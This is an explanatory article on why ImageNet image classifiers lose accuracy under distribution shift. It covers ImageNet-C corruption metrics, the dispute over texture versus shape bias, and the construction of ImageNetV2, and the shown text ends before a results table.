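# Why ImageNet classifiers fail under distribution shift, and the dispute over how to test their robustness

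## ImageNet, image classifiers and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that names the kind of object in a picture. Through most of the 2010s, researchers trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the scores rose year after year. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) then tested existing classifiers on 10,000 new photographs, gathered by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The best model of 2018 scored 83% on ImageNet's validation set, the images held back from training to measure progress, but 72% on the new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was about the same on both sets.

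The question matters in 2026 because researchers still test vision models on datasets derived from ImageNet, while most strong models are now trained on images gathered from across the web. A high score on such a test may mean that a model can classify unfamiliar kinds of images, or only that its training data included many similar ones.

### What a classifier outputs

An ImageNet classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each category. The last step usually turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest number is the prediction. There is normally no option for "none of these", so the classifier will assign even a chest X-ray to one of the 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, which may number in the tens of millions, until the correct category tends to get the highest number for the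 training images.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring category matches the label. A classifier that gets 40,000 of 50,000 test images right has a top-1 accuracy of 80%. Blind guessing among 1,000 equally common categories would get about 0.1%.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each image carries only one label because labelling every object in over a million images would have cost too much. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a model that answers "apple" is marked wrong. The yearly ImageNet competition therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted a success if any of them matched the label (top-5 accuracy). In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the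 next team, and within a year most entrants had switched to networks of the same type. The robustness literature mostly uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess.

### How researchers built ImageNet

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 noun groups with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each. WordNet is a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". They did not reach their goal, but by August 2014 the collection held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 noun groups.

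In the first of two stages, the team searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results, so the team added more queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Because only about one result in ten matched its category, the team collected over 10,000 candidate images per category on average.

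In the second stage, Deng and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to weed out pictures that didn't match their category. Recht and colleagues report that about 49,000 people in 167 countries eventually took part. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures for one category, with its definition and a link to a Wikipedia article, and selected the pictures that contained the object. The workers were accepting or rejecting a label that a search query had already proposed, which is much easier than naming an object from scratch, particularly for someone who could not tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier unprompted.

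The instructions told workers to accept an object even if something partly hid it or the scene was cluttered, but to exclude art. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, quote the rule as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. The team first had at least ten people vote on each image in an initial sample from each category, then used those votes to estimate how reliable a given tally was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. An independent group checked images from 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

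Most papers use "ImageNet" to mean a much smaller set, cut from this collection for the competition. Its list of 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, has not changed since 2012. The choice of categories is rather odd. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the total number of breeds at 118. Only three categories depict people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. There are 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per category, and 50,000 validation images, exactly 50 per category. There are also 100,000 test images, but the organisers kept their labels secret, so researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation set.

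A model trained only on ImageNet learns from almost no drawings, toys or sculptures. Every picture it learns from was returned by a search engine for the category's name and then recognised by a convincing majority of strangers. This probably favours typical views of typical specimens, though the team tried for variety. Recht and colleagues note that the training images came from several search engines, whereas nearly all of the validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Researchers treat accuracy on the validation set as *in-distribution accuracy*, meaning accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, but for ImageNet this is only a good approximation.

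### Distribution shift

The usual argument for trusting a test score assumes that the training and test images are both random draws from the same imaginary, enormous supply of labelled pictures. Accuracy on the test images is then an estimate of accuracy on the whole supply, and elementary statistics gives the margin of error. For the best model of 2018, Recht and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 83.2% on the validation set and 71.3% to 73.1% on their new photographs, a difference too large to be explained by an unlucky draw.

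The argument does not apply to pictures from a different supply. Statisticians call the supply, together with the relative frequency of everything in it, a distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Accuracy on the shifted data is *shifted accuracy*, though many papers call it out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

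The distribution gives a probability *p*(*x*, *y*) to every pairing of a picture *x* with a label *y*, and it can change in more than one way.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of pictures, *p*(*x*), changes, but the relationship between pictures and labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Suppose a model learns to recognize buses from photographs taken mostly in daylight and is then used at night. Dark pictures were rare in training and are now the norm, but a person would still label a bus in the dark as a bus.

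*Label shift* is a change in how common the categories are, *p*(*y*), while the distribution of pictures within each category, *p*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. Norfolk and Norwich terriers together make up one in 500 images in the ImageNet validation set, but they might make up nearly all of a terrier club's photo archive. Accuracy could be much lower on the archive, even if no single picture looks unusual, because the average would no longer include easier categories such as buses and bananas.

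The rule that assigns labels to images can also change. The ImageNet category "nail" means the fastener, but Recht and colleagues found that their workers often took it to mean fingernails. A test set that relied on those workers without further checks would attach the old label to different things, and a lower score on it would not be evidence about how well the model recognizes objects.

Real test sets usually mix these changes, and the people who build them try to remove the ones they do not want to measure. For example, many of the newer sets cover only some of the thousand categories, so Taori and colleagues recompute each model's ImageNet accuracy on the same categories before they compare the two numbers. Otherwise, part of the difference would come from label shift. Covariate shift is harder to specify. Nobody can write out *p*(*x*) for photographs, and as Recht and colleagues remark,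 collecting a dataset involves many design choices. Researchers can usually describe a shift only by how the images were made or collected.

### Synthetic shifts, natural shifts and the accuracy gap

A *synthetic shift* comes from altering existing images, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to the validation set, or by using a style-transfer program to make each photograph look like a painting. Taori and colleagues also include adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to cause an error. A *natural shift* comes from unaltered images that were collected differently. Cars and mobile phones have changed a good deal since the ImageNet team collected its pictures in the late 2000s, so new photographs of them would be a natural shift, even if they came from the same website.

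"Natural" here refers to where an image came from, not how lifelike it is. A cartoon of a lighthouse that somebody posted on Flickr belongs to a natural shift, while a photograph of a lighthouse that a program has repainted as a cartoon belongs to a synthetic one, even if the two look alike.

Synthetic shifts are convenient because the alteration is exactly defined, works on any image, can be adjusted in strength and normally leaves the old label correct. If accuracy falls, the alteration is the cause, since nothing else has changed. But a deployed model may never encounter anything like it. Natural shifts use real pictures, but several things tend to differ at once, such as the camera, the year and the country, so it is harder to tell what caused a drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that most existing test sets varied these factors in unspecified ways.

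For either kind, the simplest summary is the *accuracy gap*:

accuracy gap = in-distribution accuracy − shifted accuracy

For the best model of 2018 on the new photographs, that is 82.9 − 72.2 = 10.7 percentage points.

The gap counts as a failure of the model only if a model that recognized images better could have closed it. If one label in ten were wrong on the new test set and none were wrong on the old one, a perfect classifier would show a gap of ten points. This is why Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and why human accuracy matters as a check. A small gap also doesn't always mean a better model. A model that scores 50% on ordinary photographs and 45% on shifted ones has a smaller gap than a model that scores 80% and 70%, but is less accurate on both.

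### Pretraining, fine-tuning and data augmentation

Most proposed remedies change the data a model is trained on. *Pretraining* means training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest, and *fine-tuning* is the further training on that task. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one model that was pretrained on roughly a billion Instagram pictures, with users' hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000-category ImageNet set, which has about a thousandth as many images. A smaller-scale version of this approach uses the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images for pretraining and the 1,000-category set for fine-tuning.

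*Data augmentation* trains a model on altered copies of existing images, so it needs no new photographs. Each copy keeps the original's label, on the reasoning that a dog shifted slightly to the left is still a dog. Some alterations are simple. Speckle noise, for example, multiplies each pixel value by 1 + *z*, where *z* is a random number from a normal distribution. Others chain several operations together at random or use a second neural network to repaint the picture.

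What counts as a shift also depends on the training data. Noisy test images are unfamiliar to a model trained only on clean ones, but much less so to a model whose training included noisy copies. Cartoons are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, but Instagram contains them, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. So when a model pretrained on Instagram does well on cartoons, researchers may disagree about whether pretraining taught it a more general way to recognize images or it had simply seen cartoons before, and the score alone can't settle the question.

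### Three disputes

By 2020 there were several new test sets but no agreed way to interpret their results. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their paper's introduction that the robustness literature "lacks consensus on evaluation benchmarks" and contains many conflicting hypotheses.

Researchers disagree partly about why classifiers fail. One explanation is *texture bias*, the tendency of classifiers to rely on surface patterns, such as fur or brickwork, where people rely on shape. If that is right, augmentation that scrambles texture should help. Another explanation is that the training data may be too narrow, or may contain *shortcuts*, cues such as a typical background that predict the label in the training images but fail elsewhere. On that view, the remedy is more data and different data. Both explanations can be true, which has made them hard to separate.

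Researchers also disagree about which test sets measure the problem. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks and colleagues replied with natural test sets on which data augmentation improved robustness. The dispute matters because many proposed remedies had succeeded mainly on synthetic tests.

The remaining dispute is whether language models lose less accuracy under distribution shift than image classifiers do. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that language models with large-scale pretraining lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar text than earlier language models did. This leaves open how either kind of language model would compare with image classifiers, for which a shift in writing style or topic has no obvious counterpart.

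## Corrupted images and the texture explanation, 2018 to 2026

The idea that classifiers fail because they rely on texture gained support alongside a test made of corrupted photographs. Camera noise and snow disturb a picture's fine detail more than the outlines of objects, so a classifier that relied on fine detail should lose more accuracy than a person would. Some researchers therefore proposed training networks to use shape. Later experiments have supported parts of the texture explanation but have mostly counted against this remedy.

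### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made the test, called ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images. They called these corruptions and sorted them into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
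- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the picture, which gives 75 damaged copies of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to pick damage that occurs in practice. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, impulse noise can come from errors in stored data, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards its subject. Brightness is in the weather group because it varies with daylight. Where possible, the damage also varies from image to image, so each picture has a different fog pattern.

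Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur does not necessarily perform well on another, so a good score after training on the test's corruptions would overstate the network's robustness. For tuning, they supplied four other corruptions, including speckle noise and a spatter of rain or mud on the lens. Their standard was human vision, which easily handles a new Instagram filter, but they did not measure human accuracy on ImageNet-C.

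### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet, the 2012 network, got 81.9% of the images wrong in fog but only 56.5% wrong when the brightness changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors to put the corruptions on a common scale. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are a network's top-1 error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, then the corruption error is

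CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition.

Here is an example for fog. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Error rate (%) | No fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24 | 40 | 50 | 62 | 72 | 84 | 308 |
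| AlexNet | 44 | 65 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 95 | 400 |

The new network's corruption error is 308 / 400 = 77%, which means it made 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Its average error rate on the foggy images is lower, about 62%.

A network can do well on this measure simply by being more accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version, which first subtracts the error rate on undamaged images. In the example, this gives

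(308 − 5 × 24) / (400 − 5 × 44) = 188 / 180 = 104%

The numerator and denominator are each five times an average accuracy gap, so the relative version compares the network's gap with AlexNet's. The hypothetical network is more accurate than AlexNet at every severity but loses slightly more accuracy to the fog.

ImageNet-C scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark, and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE. Small differences in mCE between papers may therefore be due to the pipelines.

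### Results for successive architectures

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored the best-known architectures of the time, all trained on undamaged images. (An architecture is the layout of a network's layers and connections.) A selection of their results, in percent:

| Network | Error on undamaged images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
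| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Mean corruption error (mCE) fell by almost a quarter between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that most of the experiments below also use, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate but that their robustness to corruption itself had "barely changed".

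That conclusion depends on how robustness is measured. When the published figures are converted back into accuracy and averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to about 21%, a loss of 35 points, and ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 37 points. ResNet-50 was no better in points lost, but it kept a larger share of its accuracy, about half compared with less than two-fifths for AlexNet.

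The newer networks in the table improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on undamaged images, but its mCE was 8.5 points lower, and making networks larger helped further. Applying a denoising filter to the images first raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Adding photographs repainted in the style of paintings to the training data lowered it from 76.7% to 69.3%. A group centred on the University of Tübingen had created the repainted photographs and had a theory about why they helped.

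### The cue-conflict experiment

All the networks in the table are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors across a picture and combine their responses over many layers. Some results conflicted with many researchers' assumption that the early layers detect edges and the later ones assemble these into wheels, ears and eventually whole objects. Brendel and Bethge had built networks called BagNets, which process a picture only in small windows and cannot use the arrangement of its parts. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

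Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture when the two conflict. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin. For manufactured objects, they often used many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles for "bottle texture". They kept only pictures that four networks all classified correctly. Otherwise, a network's failure to respond to a texture might have meant only that it could not recognize that texture.

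They then used a style-transfer program to repaint the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 *cue-conflict images*. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

Ten people classified the same images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise meant to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with a network fairer. The participant then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

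The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, AlexNet in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so a substantial number of answers matched neither cue and were left out of the score. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the team told them to ignore shape and go by texture.

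The networks' texture bias was less pronounced in a control experiment where Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. They considered these images harder to interpret because texture and shape were not clearly separate in them. Critics later made a similar complaint about the style-transfer images.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether a CNN would learn shape if texture stopped being useful. They repainted every ImageNet image once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A repainted lemur keeps its outline but takes its texture from the painting, so texture no longer helps predict the label.

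The BagNet results suggest that repainting the images removed much of the useful local texture. Even after training on the repainted images, the BagNet with 9-pixel windows reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0% on them, whereas a full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The team made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer program, so familiarity with one program's output cannot fully explain the increase.

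The other benefits came from networks with different mixtures of training data:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8% |

Training on both sets gave the lowest mCE and strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which was in the training data. The fine-tuned version was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network. When the team used it to locate objects in pictures, a standard score rose from 70.7 to 75.1.

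But the network with the 81% shape bias, trained on repainted images alone, did no better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one. It made fewer errors with noise and more with defocus, zoom blur and JPEG compression. Averaged over all the corruptions, the published figures give an error rate of about 61% for both networks. The shape-biased network was much less accurate on undamaged images, however, so corruption lowered its accuracy by about 21 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary one. On ImageNet-C, it therefore counts as more robust only if robustness is measured by the accuracy lost rather than by the errors made on corrupted images. It did better than the ordinary network on nearly all of a separate group of distortions, with blur again the exception.

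Geirhos and colleagues argued from these results that texture bias makes networks fragile and that more shape bias cures the problem. In their account, texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training does little to make a network learn anything else. Noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave shape relatively stable, so a network that depends on texture fails on images with these distortions. They thought that a preference for shape could also explain why people cope so well with distorted images. Texture bias could cause fragility even if more shape bias didn't cure it, for instance if a network that learned to ignore texture lost useful information along with the misleading kind.

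### Where texture bias comes from

Geirhos and colleagues attributed texture bias to the training data rather than the CNN architecture, because the same architecture could learn to use shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, also had the bias.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith examined the training procedure as well in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Burgert, Stoll and colleagues report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that Hermann's team traced the bias mainly to training objectives and data augmentation, and found that augmentations such as blurring could increase shape bias more than a change of architecture did.

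Accounts of their result on cropping differ. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reports that random crops were the augmentation most likely to make a network more texture-biased. This is plausible, because a tight crop of a cat often removes the outline and leaves the fur. But Burgert and colleagues list cropping among the techniques that increase shape bias. Both could be right if the effect depends on how the images are cropped.

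The connection between texture bias and robustness is harder to interpret if augmentation can create or remove that bias. If a network trained on blurred images has more shape bias and does better on blurred test images, the training may have caused both, and the shape bias may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by suppressing texture in the training images while keeping information about shape, chiefly edges. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that this increased shape bias but did not improve robustness to common corruptions. Burgert and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the point that stylization may improve robustness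 whether or not it increases shape bias. Stylized-ImageNet might therefore have succeeded because of the variety of surfaces in its training data, and the shape bias might be a side effect.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) criticizes an earlier experiment that appears to be this one. It argues that edges are a poor substitute for shape when something partly hides the object, and that the tests covered few naturally occurring disturbances other than frost. Even so, a single counterexample is enough to show that more shape bias does not always bring robustness. Finding out whether it usually does requires testing many networks.

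Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. Some were trained with particular augmentations, some with Stylized-ImageNet, and some with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Earlier studies had often compared different architectures, so a newer design might have raised both shape bias and robustness without any link between them. When Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture fixed, many of the correlations in the earlier literature disappeared.

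Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much, the opposite of what the texture explanation predicts. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse on ImageNet-A than the best network, whose shape bias was 17%. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the other networks. They concluded that no single bias they tested, including shape bias, could explain how well a network generalizes across all these tests.

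Golpayegani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations, changing one at a time. They used 100 of the ImageNet categories to save computing time, and tested the network on 17 sets of altered images. Five changed the style of the pictures, for example into sketches or silhouettes, and twelve added noise, blur or similar damage. As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style sets usually rose and accuracy on the noise sets fell.

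The fall on noise is stronger evidence than the rise on the style sets, because the texture explanation predicted an improvement on noise. Part of the rise is built into the comparison, since one of the five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images that Golpayegani and colleagues also used to measure shape bias.

Several of the most useful augmentations had no obvious connection with texture. Darkening the training images raised average accuracy over the 17 sets the most, followed by stretching and squeezing parts of the picture, and then by shifting the picture sideways. The stretching raised accuracy on the noise sets from 43.0% to 48.7%, and on unaltered images from 89.1% to 94.9%, but barely changed it on the style sets. Golpayegani and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet photographs have similar lighting and mostly show centred objects from a limited range of angles. Each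 augmented training set was also twice as large as the original, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

These comparisons all measured shape bias with cue-conflict images. Burgert and colleagues doubt that such images can show what a network depends on. Suppose a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The skin may just be the more conspicuous cue in a strange picture, and the network may still recognize ordinary cats mainly by their shape.

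They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues made and used the images. The texture pictures contain colour and pieces of outline as well as texture; for example, a photograph of many clocks supplies the texture for an aeroplane. The style-transfer program paints the texture over the background too, so the image contains more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that were outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

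Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. They removed shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shape of its smaller parts, which they call local shape. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

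Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into 16 categories under these conditions. This time the people chose from written category names or answered "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with text.

| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
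|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture and nearly three-quarters when the tiles disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape, but some other CNNs with modern training still depended on it heavily.

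The comparison between the columns would be fair only if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape, but by the team's own measurements it did not. On a scale where the original image scores 1, the filter left a texture score of about 0.52, while the 6-by-6 shuffling left a shape score of about 0.18. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's performance considerably more. Shuffling also creates straight seams between the tiles, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it and may introduce such artefacts.

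The choice of photographs also matters. Most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and people can usually tell a cat from a truck without seeing any fur. Distinguishing one breed of terrier from another probably requires finer detail. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, much less than in the 16-category test. But it kept only 24% when the tiles disrupted local shape, and 88% of the categories depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included corn, zebra and spider's web.

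Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as texture because the same pattern repeats across the picture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. But Burgert and colleagues' results also affect how to interpret the BagNets, which can classify many ImageNet pictures from small patches without using the patches' arrangement. If an ordinary ResNet-50 worked the same way, shuffling the tiles should have reduced its accuracy much less than it did. Even when texture is sufficient for a task, a network trained on that task may also use other features.

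### Texture in ordinary photographs

Hoak and colleagues agreed that cue-conflict images contain an overwhelming amount of texture and that ordinary photographs would be a better test, but they found strong texture effects in photographs too. They began with 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid", "fluffy" and "cobwebbed", and recorded which ImageNet categories a ResNet-50 assigned them to. Many of the associations made sense, such as waffle patterns with waffle irons. The network assigned more than 25,000 of the pictures to a category with over 96% confidence, so texture can be enough for a confident answer even if the picture contains no object.

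Hoak and colleagues assigned a texture to each real photograph by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its typical output for each of the 56 textures and choosing the closest match. On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy was up to 66% higher for photographs with the most common texture of their category than for the others. On ImageNet-A, more than 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the most common one for their true category. The researchers concluded that texture bias explains the confident errors that classifiers make on these images.

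This method is partly circular, because the network's own output determines the texture label. If a network wrongly classifies a photograph as a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for textures it classifies as honeycombs. The method will then return one of those textures, whether or not a texture caused the error. Since ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers got wrong, one would expect the texture label not to match the true category in most cases.

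Hoak and colleagues checked their labels against human judgment. Ten graduate students each chose the best of four textures for 200 photographs and agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". So the labels reflect something visible in many pictures. But the photographs in this check came from the ordinary validation set, while the claim about confident errors rests on ImageNet-A. Changing only the texture of a real photograph would give better evidence, and the experiment of Burgert and colleagues comes closer to that, despite its uneven filters.

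### The texture explanation in 2026

It is still true that CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training usually follow texture on cue-conflict images, whereas people usually follow shape. Texture probably causes some of the errors that classifiers make on real photographs, but nobody in this dispute has measured how many without using a circular method or suppressing the cues unevenly. The case for increasing shape bias as a remedy is weaker, because more shape bias has sometimes come with less robustness to noise. This makes it a poor target for anyone who wants a robust network.

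A more promising idea is that a robust classifier can use whichever cues remain. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 no matter which cue the team removed, and CLIP came closest to the human results. The idea would also explain why training with conflicting cues can help if it does not force the network to give one of them up. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), cited by Hoak and colleagues, networks that learned from both shape and texture became more accurate and did better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

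The best balance of cues also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, suppressing texture reduced performance much more than it had with everyday photographs, presumably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of their medical datasets. For tasks like these, training a network to ignore everything except shape could easily make it perform worse.

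Adding stylized images to the training data still helps classifiers handle the corruptions in ImageNet-C, whatever the reason. Many of those corruptions may already be familiar to models trained on images from across the web, and researchers have since built a successor called LAION-C. Taori and colleagues found that gains on altered images need not carry over to unaltered ones.

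## A second ImageNet test set and the dispute over its accuracy drop, 2019 to 2020

Classifiers also lose accuracy on unaltered photographs that nobody picked for being difficult, such as the 10,000 that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. They had reason to think the old scores might be too high, because researchers had been comparing and adjusting models on the same 50,000 validation images for years. Keeping whichever settings score best on a fixed set of images may raise the score without improving the model, which is usually called *adaptive overfitting*.

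ImageNet classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2, a new test set built by Recht and colleagues, than on the original test set. Overfitting was an unlikely cause. Another group soon argued that most of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues had selected their photographs.

### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, for photographs from July 2012 to July 2013. This period began the day after the final release of the 2012 competition data. Earlier photographs would have matched ImageNet's own period better, but the ImageNet team might already have used most of the good ones, and the new set might have included near-duplicates of ImageNet images. For categories with too few usable results, the search ran to July 2014. The team sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking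 might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet and so favoured pictures that such models already recognize. They collected 208,145 candidates.

At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged each candidate image, in grids like those of the original project. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who accept its proposed label, so an image that eight of ten workers accept as a goldfish has a selection frequency of 0.8.

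The original project's vote thresholds were not public, and its workers could not be brought back. Recht and colleagues therefore mixed at least six old validation images into every grid, so that the same workers produced selection frequencies for both old and new images. For each category, they sorted the old images by selection frequency into five bins, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures were in the 0.6–0.8 bin, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. They matched each category separately because selection frequencies varied widely between categories. Pictures of African elephants were usually between 0.8 and 1, while pictures of nails were much lower.

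Finally, the team looked at every image and replaced those that were mislabeled, were near-duplicates or seemed unlike the originals. At one stage, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The review took 33 rounds, and the team ran no classifiers on the images until it was over. When they later tested classifiers on earlier drafts of the test set, they found that the review had raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so it had not accidentally made the test harder.

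### Three versions of the test set

Recht and colleagues also drew two easier versions from the same candidates, each with 10,000 images, ten per category. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original validation set.

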